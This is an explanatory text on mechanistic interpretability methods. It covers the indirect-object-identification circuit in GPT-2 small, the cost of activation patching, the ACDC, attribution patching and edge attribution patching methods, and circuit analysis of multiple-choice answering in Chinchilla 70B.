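The search began by patching the path from each head at the final token to the last state of the residual stream. Only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

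That suggested that the heads copy the names they attend to. To test this on names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the matrices that a head applies to the tokens it attends to, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. For each of the three name movers, that name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

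Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers passed the same copying test with the sign of their output reversed (98%, compared with 12% for an average head). Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when its prediction is wrong.

### Why the name movers choose "Mary"

The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Their values seemed only to carry the name to be copied. Their keys at "Mary" come from a position before the second "John", so they were unlikely to hold much information about the repetition. That left the queries, which the heads compute at the final token.

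Path patching from each earlier head to the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) supports this connection with a different method. On 100 IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys.

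The S-inhibition heads could steer attention by the name itself ("avoid John") or by its position ("avoid the first name"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four heads from sentences in which one or both signals differed, and put them into the original run. They used an ordinary patch, because later name movers respond to earlier ones and path patching would have suppressed those interactions. With "John and Mary ... John" as the original sentence, the results were:

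| Sentence supplying the outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary ... John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob ... Alice | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| Mary and John ... John | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob ... Bob | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| John and Mary ... Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

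Whenever the two signals conflicted, position won. The effects are close to additive. If S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and S_name is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name, then the logit difference is roughly

2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_name

with a mean error of about 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal seems to be relative. Taking the outputs from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

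### How the model detects the repetition

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but their output contains the position of the first. Earlier heads must therefore have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching from heads at this token to the S-inhibition heads' values found four that mattered.

Two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a previous-token head has copied information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head uses that information to find "Potter" and raise its logit. As expected, further path patching, to the keys of 5.5 and 6.9, found two previous-token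 heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

The induction heads have an unusual role here, because the circuit uses their output as evidence of where the first "John" was and doesn't need the word "and". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore supply the position signal but very little of the name signal, which the S-inhibition heads presumably get from the second "John" itself.

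Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads to the circuit: 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Their attention patterns resemble those of the other two types but are more diffuse, and Wang and colleagues describe the heads as fuzzy versions of those types.

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from text unrelated to the task. On sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest in the model for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode a position, and they skipped some checks on the heads' weights for lack of time.

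Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that even the standard account of induction is incomplete. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, it explained 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding paths, such as ones that match several preceding tokens instead of one, raised this to 73.5%. One of the heads also tended to repeat earlier words whether or not the context matched.

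### The backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to break.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had barely affected the output before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect of more than 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers even in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the two names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and 9.7 attends to the second.

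The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery. After the knockout, head 11.10 lowered the right name's logit less than before, and head 10.7 raised it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that these heads attend to a name that earlier heads are already promoting, then lower its logit. When the input they received from the name movers came from a sentence with three unrelated names, they attended almost equally to the two candidates, with a gap in attention of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. The negative heads therefore no longer single out "Mary" for suppression once nothing promotes it.

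It is less clear why the model has backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But commenters discussing *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* mention apparent backup heads in GPT-Neo, which they describe as trained without dropout. The name "backup" may also be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these heads counteract the main signal in the intact model too, and that ablation only releases this opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit fit this account.

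The effect itself is not in doubt, and *ObserverBench* (2026) reproduces it by ablating whole groups of heads. It is a serious problem for any search that removes components and looks for damage, because the three heads that normally write the answer appear almost dispensable. It may also partly explain why noising gives head 9.9 a far lower score than denoising does.

### Three tests of the circuit

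Wang and colleagues needed to know whether other heads were still missing, and whether all 26 belonged in the circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs alone, with the average value in place of every head outside it, and let F(M) be the average for the whole model. Faithfulness then depends on the size of the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit scored 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the model's performance. (The appendix lists the intact circuit at 2.62, which would be 74%, so the two figures probably come from different runs.) The percentage also depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model.

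Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that errors on individual prompts can cancel because the gap compares two averages. If the model scored 2 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit scored 5 and 2, the gap would be zero even though the circuit differed from the model by 3 on each prompt. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later ran a stricter test in which the average logit difference was only 50% of the model's.

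Faithfulness also cannot detect missing duplicates. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and asks whether the two still agree. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

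|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". In the example, taking K to be the circuit that the researcher found exposes the problem, because nothing is left of the circuit while the model still works.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. Random subsets and whole classes, such as all the name movers, gave small scores. The researchers then built subsets greedily, drawing ten heads at random at each step and adding the one that widened the gap most. These subsets scored as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence).

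A gap of that size is almost as large as the whole behaviour, so the circuit clearly fails the test as defined. The failure is also hard to interpret. One of the subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and that mix doesn't show which part is missing. Testing only random subsets or whole classes of heads would have made the circuit look complete.

The minimality test looks for heads that do not belong. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads whose removal makes v matter, so that

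|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. For example, the circuit scored 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed and 1.01 with 8.10 put back. The difference of 0.77 is 22% of the model's original score. Every head had some set K for which its score was at least 1%. The lowest scores belonged to two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, which each changed the logit difference by only 0.04 after Wang and colleagues had removed other heads.

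This standard is lenient because the researcher chooses K separately for each head, often to bring out its effect, and an effect in either direction counts. Head 9.6 passed even though the logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11 when it was removed after the other two name movers. The test shows that each head can affect the result, but not that each one contributes much in the intact model.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

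Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit from the 13 most obvious heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, and two each of the duplicate-token and induction heads. It had no negative or backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The missing negative heads probably explain much of this, since they lower the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed both from the full circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, higher than the whole model's. A circuit can therefore come closer to the model's logit difference by leaving out something the model does.

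The naive circuit failed the completeness test much more easily than the full circuit. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model performed far better. Without the name movers, for instance, the model still has its backup heads, but the naive circuit has nothing to replace them. The full circuit's 13 extra heads made it more complete under these removals, but under the worst removals, found by greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

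The IOI circuit has become a standard reference for later work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most replicated task in the field and checks six automated search methods partly by how many of the published heads they recover. This check is useful but does not fully measure accuracy, because the greedy search showed that the published list is incomplete, and a method would get no credit for finding the missing heads.

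### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two names and the part in which John hands something over. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

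This is good evidence that repetition matters, and it comes from a prediction about behaviour rather than another patch. But the simple procedure would discard both names here, and the model still preferred the right one more than three-quarters of the time, so something beyond the procedure must distinguish them. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the extra "Mary", a pattern their analysis did not cover. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

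### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on these because only attention moves information between tokens, and they left the MLPs running normally in every circuit. Yet knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, but knocking out all eleven after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The model evidently needs some of these later MLPs, but the circuit does not show which ones or what they do. Wang and colleagues also did not explain the normalisation steps, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

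"Interpretability in the Wild" includes only a preliminary analysis of a larger model, GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, a small set of heads affected the logits directly. But not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggests that the larger model does something more complicated.

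## Why is patching expensive, and how does attribution patching cut the cost?

Activation patching needs a new forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, for every value it tests. Wang and colleagues could search GPT-2 small largely by hand because the model is small. A larger model has more values to test, and each pass takes more compute.

### Counting the passes

Chinchilla 70B, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, shows how fast the numbers grow. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced it, the model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. The table gives the passes that each kind of sweep needs for one pair of prompts, assuming four neurons for every dimension of the stream:

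| What the sweep tests | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at each layer and token, 15-token prompt | 180 | 1,200 |
| Each head, at all tokens together | 144 | 5,120 |
| Each pair of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 12.9 million |
| The same pairs, with queries, keys and values separate | 28,512 | 38.8 million |
| Each neuron at each token, 1,024-token prompt | 37.7 million | 2.7 billion |

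The number of pairs of heads grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so any two layers contribute 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and there are 3,160 ways to choose two layers.

Each pass through Chinchilla also takes about 600 times as much computation as a pass through GPT-2 small, because the computation per pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Testing every head therefore takes about 21,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small, and testing every pair of heads takes about 800,000 times as much.

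*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2.7 billion neurons to show why exhaustive patching is impractical. The sweep would run 2.7 billion prompts of 1,024 tokens through Chinchilla, or about 2.7 trillion tokens. Training the model took 1.4 trillion tokens, with about three times as much computation per token because training also needs a backward pass. The sweep would therefore take about two-thirds as much computation as training. Skipping the layers and tokens that a patch can't affect would still leave about a quarter of the work. The result would also describe only one pair of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged their path patching over more than 200.

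Coarse sweeps remain practical. Patching the residual stream of Chinchilla at every layer and token of a short prompt takes 1,200 passes, and Kramár and colleagues say that their faster methods offer no benefit for large components and short prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with such sweeps, moving to smaller components, and using path patching last. Testing every head of Chinchilla at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 5.2 million passes, while testing each head at all positions together and then splitting only the top 20 by position would take about 25,600.

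However, a coarse patch can hide components that work against each other. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, and patching the whole layer would measure only their combined effect. Starting with coarse patches and moving to finer ones also helps little when the goal is to find which of 12.9 million connections matter.

### ACDC: automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the search for connections. As Wang and colleagues did, it starts at the output and works backward, looking for the components that feed each important node. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and how finely to divide the model, and then work out what the resulting circuit does.

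The usual metric is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here P is the full model's prediction and Q is the prediction of the candidate circuit. The algorithm also needs a threshold, τ, and proceeds as follows:

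1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Take the whole graph as the candidate circuit and begin at the output node.
3. Cut one edge into that node by giving the node the sender's corrupted value. Run the candidate circuit on the clean prompts and compute the divergence.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
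5. Repeat for the other edges into the node, then move back to the next node, until reaching the input.

Testing each edge takes a separate forward pass. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the output, so the search can skip it. A higher threshold removes more edges, so the circuit is smaller and the search is faster.

ACDC tests each edge after it has already removed others from the model, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Conmy and colleagues observed this in one of their tasks.

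GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when the graph includes the MLPs and the embedding and gives each head separate query, key and value inputs. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, which has 262 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count. On IOI, one run of ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but none was a negative name mover. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative heads, but it also included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, overstates these results when it describes ACDC as having rediscovered complete circuits for both tasks.

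The nine-head run took eight minutes on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. It used 50 sentences from a single template and did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. A graph of Chinchilla built as in the eight-minute run has about 1,150 times as many edges, and each pass takes about 600 times as much computation. If the search pruned the same share of edges at each stage, it would take about ten years on an equally fast processor with enough memory.

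ACDC is also sensitive to the metric it uses. To measure how well it recovered published circuits, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold τ and plotted the share of the circuit's edges that ACDC found against the share of other edges that it wrongly kept. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. On IOI, the AUC was 0.869 with KL divergence but 0.589 with logit difference. On Greater-Than, it was 0.853 with KL divergence, but with the difference in probability between right and wrong years it was 0.461, which is worse than guessing.

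These task-specific metrics reward ACDC for discarding anything that works against the right answer, so the resulting circuit can perform the task more strongly than the full model does. When ACDC used logit difference as its metric, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold.

The published circuits are incomplete, so some of the apparent errors may be real discoveries. Conmy and colleagues therefore also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, because a program called tracr had built them to carry out specific algorithms. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. When it used values from corrupted prompts instead, its AUC was only 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. Resample ablation is usually the more careful choice for language models, but no kind of ablation worked best everywhere.

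### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC saves the researcher's time but still runs the model once for every edge it tests. Nanda introduced attribution patching (AtP), which estimates the results of all those runs. It treats the model as approximately linear, so that a small change to an internal value has a proportional effect on the output.

To derive the estimate, choose one place in the model and let a be the value there, a list of numbers. Run the corrupted prompt with a set to any value, let later layers compute as usual, and call the resulting metric L(a). A denoising patch changes the value from a_corr to a_clean, so its effect is L(a_clean) − L(a_corr). A Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

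L(a_clean) = L(a_corr) + (a_clean − a_corr) · ∇L(a_corr) + higher-order terms

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the metric changes as each number in a changes. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

effect of the patch ≈ Σᵢ (a_clean,ᵢ − a_corr,ᵢ) × ∂L/∂aᵢ

with the derivatives taken at a_corr. To get the score for a component, the experimenter multiplies each number's change by its derivative and adds up the products.

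Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass supplies the derivatives for every place in the model. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, works back from the output through the layers. On the way to the derivatives for the weights, which training uses, it computes the derivatives for the activations, which attribution patching uses. The experimenter runs one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get their activations, then one backward pass. After that, scoring any component takes only multiplication and addition.

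Each derivative accounts for every later path through which a value can affect the metric, so the score estimates the same total effect that an ordinary patch measures.

A small example shows both the calculation and the error. Suppose that a head outputs two numbers, x and y, and that the rest of the model turns them into the metric

L(x, y) = 2x + xy

The metric is 3 for the corrupted output, (1, 1), and 6 for the clean output, (1.5, 2). A real patch has an effect of 3.

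The derivative with respect to x is 2 + y, and the derivative with respect to y is x. At the corrupted output these are 3 and 1. The changes in x and y are 0.5 and 1, so the estimate is

0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5

Patching x alone would have an effect of 1.5 and patching y alone an effect of 1, so the estimate is exact for each number separately. It misses the product of the two changes, 0.5, which appears only when both numbers change. If each change were half as large, the real effect would be 1.375 and the estimate 1.25, so the error would be 0.125, a quarter of what it was. Attribution patching should therefore work best for patches that change little.

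Linearity also makes the scores easy to combine. A head's score across the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each token, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The scores of heads in different layers cannot be added in this way, because the earlier head's score already includes its effect through the later one.

### How much it saves

Nanda estimated the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 25 heads in each. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes

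48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000

forward passes. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so attribution patching costs about as much as four. The saving is 30,000-fold. For individual neurons in the same model it would be more than seven million-fold, because the number of real patches rises to about 31 million while the cost of the estimate hardly changes.

Nanda acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a coarse-to-fine search would need far fewer passes than patching every head at every position. But attribution patching gives the fine-grained scores without relying on a coarse sweep to decide where to look.

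### Clean or corrupted gradients

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, because the post is mainly about denoising. Kramár and colleagues estimate noising instead, so they take it on the clean prompt and reverse the difference:

effect of the patch ≈ (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇L(a_clean)

In this formula, L comes from a run on the clean prompt. The two versions can give the same component scores that differ in size as well as sign. In the example above, the derivatives at the clean output are 4 and 1.5, so the noising estimate is −0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1.5 = −3.5. The real effect is −3, so the clean gradient overestimates the size of the effect, while the corrupted gradient underestimates it. In a full model, the real effects of noising and denoising can also differ, for the reasons given earlier.

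The gradient has to come from a run in which the model behaves sensibly, but the replacement values can be zeros or averages instead of activations from another run. Attribution patching then estimates the effect of zero or mean ablation.

Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging. Otherwise a component that raised the metric on some pairs and lowered it on others could get a score near zero.

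### The origin of the method

Nanda's post describes an unfinished project that Nanda worked on at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Kramár and colleagues date the post to 2022, while Heimersheim and Nanda date it to 2023. The later year is probably right, since the post mentions ACDC as new work.

The formula is older than the project. Kramár and colleagues cite similar approximations from 2016 and 2017 in research on pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a network so that it takes less compute to run. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked attention heads for pruning by multiplying each head's output by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting that output to zero. Conmy and colleagues replaced the zero with a corrupted value to compare this score with ACDC. They note that the result matches attribution patching except for an absolute value. Nanda's contribution was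 to use the approximation for matched prompts and to work out when to trust it.

### Nanda's tests

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, but good for the outputs of all later MLPs and of whole attention layers.

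The failure on the residual stream surprised Nanda most near the final layer, where little computation remains and a linear estimate should be almost exact. Normalisation causes the failure because it rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, normalisation gives it length 1, and the metric is its second coordinate after normalisation. The corrupted stream is (0, −1) and the clean stream is (0, 1), so a real patch raises the metric from −1 to 1. But the gradient at the corrupted stream is zero, because rescaling cancels any small change in length and a very slight turn leaves the second coordinate almost unchanged. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of 0, when the true effect is 2.

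A single head usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so patching it changes the stream's length and direction much less. Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant when computing gradients, which would give the right answer of 2 in this example. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help with residual-stream patches, but leave testing it to future work.

Replacing the whole residual stream also changes many pieces of information at once, and a linear estimate leaves out the interactions between them. Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is that GPT-2 small uses it as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point halfway between two of them need not represent anything meaningful, so the gradient at one token is unlikely to predict the effect of switching to another.

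Attribution patching makes a different kind of error on the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail. It can give a backup head a large score when a real patch has little effect. As the patch moves from corrupted to clean, the head's response changes considerably, but these changes largely cancel by the end, and the gradient captures only the start. Nanda considers this error partly useful because it draws attention to a redundant component that patching would miss.

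These results come from one task in one small model, and Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers use the estimates to choose the most promising components, then test those with real patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same procedure and call the second stage verification. If an unimportant component has a high score, a real patch soon reveals the mistake. But an important component with a low score may never be tested, so false negatives are more serious. They can occur when attention is saturated or when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

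Nanda's main defence of attribution patching is that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails. For instance, if the output changes only when two heads change together, patching either one alone also has no effect. The normalisation example is an exception, because activation patching has a large effect there.

### From nodes to edges

Attribution patching saves even more computation on connections between components. Nanda estimates a connection's effect by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. When Nanda did this for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring connections included some of the main ones in the IOI circuit. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, received large contributions to its values from the induction heads and from duplicate-token head 3.0, and it affected the name movers through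 their queries. Path patching had found the same route with real interventions.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a complete search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge that carries the value e, the score is

|(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. They average the scores over pairs of prompts, sort the edges, and keep the k highest as the circuit.

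EAP still needs only one backward pass, even though there are far more edges than nodes. A node's input is the sum of the values on the edges that enter it. A small change to any of those values changes the input by the same amount, so all the edges into a node share one gradient. In GPT-2 small, almost all of the 32,923 edges run from one of 157 senders (the embedding, the heads and the MLPs) to one of 445 inputs, and the gradients at those inputs are enough to score them all.

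The number of passes ACDC needs can grow only about as fast as the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues wrongly say that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes. EAP still scales far better, taking two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts however many edges there are.

They compared the two methods on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, a task in which a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. As before, they measured how well each method recovered the published circuit. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They also wanted to rank the edges by real patches, but this took too much compute even for GPT-2 small, so they could do it only for Docstring.

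Part of the reason EAP does better than ACDC, even though it only approximates the patches that ACDC actually runs, may be that ACDC removes an edge if cutting it improves a task-specific metric, while EAP ranks edges by absolute score. When Syed and colleagues grouped the IOI scores by type of head, edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive scores, meaning that corrupting them should raise the logit difference. EAP can keep such edges, but ACDC discards them when logit difference is the metric. Conmy and colleagues had earlier reported results consistent with this. With logit difference as the metric on IOI, their version of the 2019 pruning score reached an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.589 for ACDC.

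On Docstring, attribution patching scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patches, so accurate estimates are not the explanation. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. They examined the worst cases by moving an edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. These edges all came from the model's embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unnatural input for the later layers.

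EAP only has to rank the right edges near the top, so it can tolerate errors of this kind. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. But the comparison measures only agreement with circuits that people found by hand, not whether EAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour better than ACDC's do.

### Why KL divergence does not work with EAP

Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but Syed and colleagues could not use it for EAP. The divergence compares the patched model with the original model on the clean prompt. Before any patch, the two are identical, so the divergence is zero. This is its minimum, because it can never be negative, so the gradient there is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

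For example, if a model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each, a patch that changes this to 60% and 40% produces a divergence of 0.020, and one that changes it to 70% and 30% produces 0.087. ACDC can compare these values with its threshold because it applies each patch. EAP uses only the slope of the divergence at the starting point, which is zero in both cases.

Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as logit difference, whose gradients generally do not vanish on the clean prompt. The problem arises because the gradient is taken in the same run that serves as the reference. A gradient taken on the corrupted prompt, as in Nanda's version, would usually be non-zero, because the model's prediction there already differs from the clean one. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, which proposes a different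 way to find circuits, lists slow runtime, approximation errors and the need for non-zero gradients as drawbacks of existing methods.

Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. If EAP reduced GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, ACDC would need at most about 1,000 passes per prompt instead of nearly 33,000. On Docstring, the combination recovered the published circuit better than EAP alone. ACDC can remove edges that EAP scored too highly, but it cannot restore edges that EAP discarded.

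## How was circuit analysis done on Chinchilla 70B?

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) wanted to know whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would still work on a much larger model. They used logit attribution, rather than gradient-based estimates of patching effects, to pick out 45 of the 5,200 attention heads and MLPs in Chinchilla 70B, and patched only those.

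### Why multiple-choice questions

The team studied how Chinchilla answers questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four options, labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (" so the next token should be just a letter.

Three models of the Chinchilla family took the test with five worked examples in the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues scored them by the letter they preferred and, separately, by the option text they preferred:

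| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The 7B model evidently knew some of the answers but could not use that knowledge to pick the right letter. A made-up task that needs no knowledge confirmed this. The models were given a string such as "concent" and had to give the letter of the option, out of four, that was the same string. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models' loss (the negative log probability of the right letter) matched that of a model that gives each letter a probability of 25%, so they had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to choose the right one.

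The task therefore needed a large model, at least in this family, but had a simple algorithmic core. The team studied only this core, which is how Chinchilla goes from knowing the right answer's text to producing its letter, not how it knows the answer. They used six topics on which the model did particularly well and included no worked examples in the prompts.

The researchers suspected that only the 70B model could answer multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. Results from later models support this. A Qwen 2.5 model studied in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* answers them well above chance with only 1.5 billion parameters. Olmo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, went from near-random to near-perfect accuracy on a simple copying version of the task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

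### Ranking components by direct effect

A model's logits are a sum of contributions from its components, provided that the scaling factor in the final normalisation stays fixed. Lieberum and colleagues ran Chinchilla once on each prompt and saved the output f of every head and MLP at the final token. They also saved r, the root mean square of the final residual stream, by which the model divides the stream before computing logits. A component's direct contribution to the logits is then

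Δ = W f / r

where W is the matrix that converts a residual-stream vector into one logit per token. Holding r fixed is usually a good approximation, because patching any one component changes it little.

The team kept only the logits of A, B, C and D, and subtracted the mean of the four from each. For example, if B is right and a head adds 0.9 to B's logit and 0.1 to each of the others, the mean is 0.3 and the head's net effect is 0.6. A head that adds 2 to all four letters scores zero, even though it may help the model to answer with a letter at all. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have kept such heads. The team found several such components but left them out, because they wanted to explain how the model chooses between the letters.

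Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had moderately large effects and many more had small ones. The 45 with the largest positive effects, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effects. That sum excludes components that consistently lowered the correct letter's logit, so the circuit cannot include anything like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

Logit attribution scored all 5,200 components with one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass. Patching each component individually would have taken 5,200 passes per pair of prompts, compared with 45 for patching only the 45 components. However, logit attribution misses any effect a component has through later components. Lieberum and colleagues cite the 2019 pruning method as an example of a gradient-based ranking.

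### Patching the 45 components

For the patching experiments, the team sampled pairs of unrelated questions, for example one whose right answer is C and a second whose right answer is A. They ran the first question, replaced a component's output at the final token with its output from the second, and measured the change in the net logit of A. This is denoising, although neither prompt is corrupted in the sense of having no right answer. A fully successful patch makes the model answer A to the first question.

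Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the loss and accuracy that Chinchilla achieves when it reads the second question. This is a fairly mild test, because the 45 supply most of the positive direct effect, so replacing them all should change the answer unless the rest of the model counteracts the change. The test shows that these components are sufficient at the end of the computation, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small had to work with every other head ablated.

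In the separate patches, a component's total effect matched its direct effect only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. Later layers might scale down logits that are too strong, or the mixture of activations from two prompts might disturb the model. Holding r fixed might also have distorted the direct effects.

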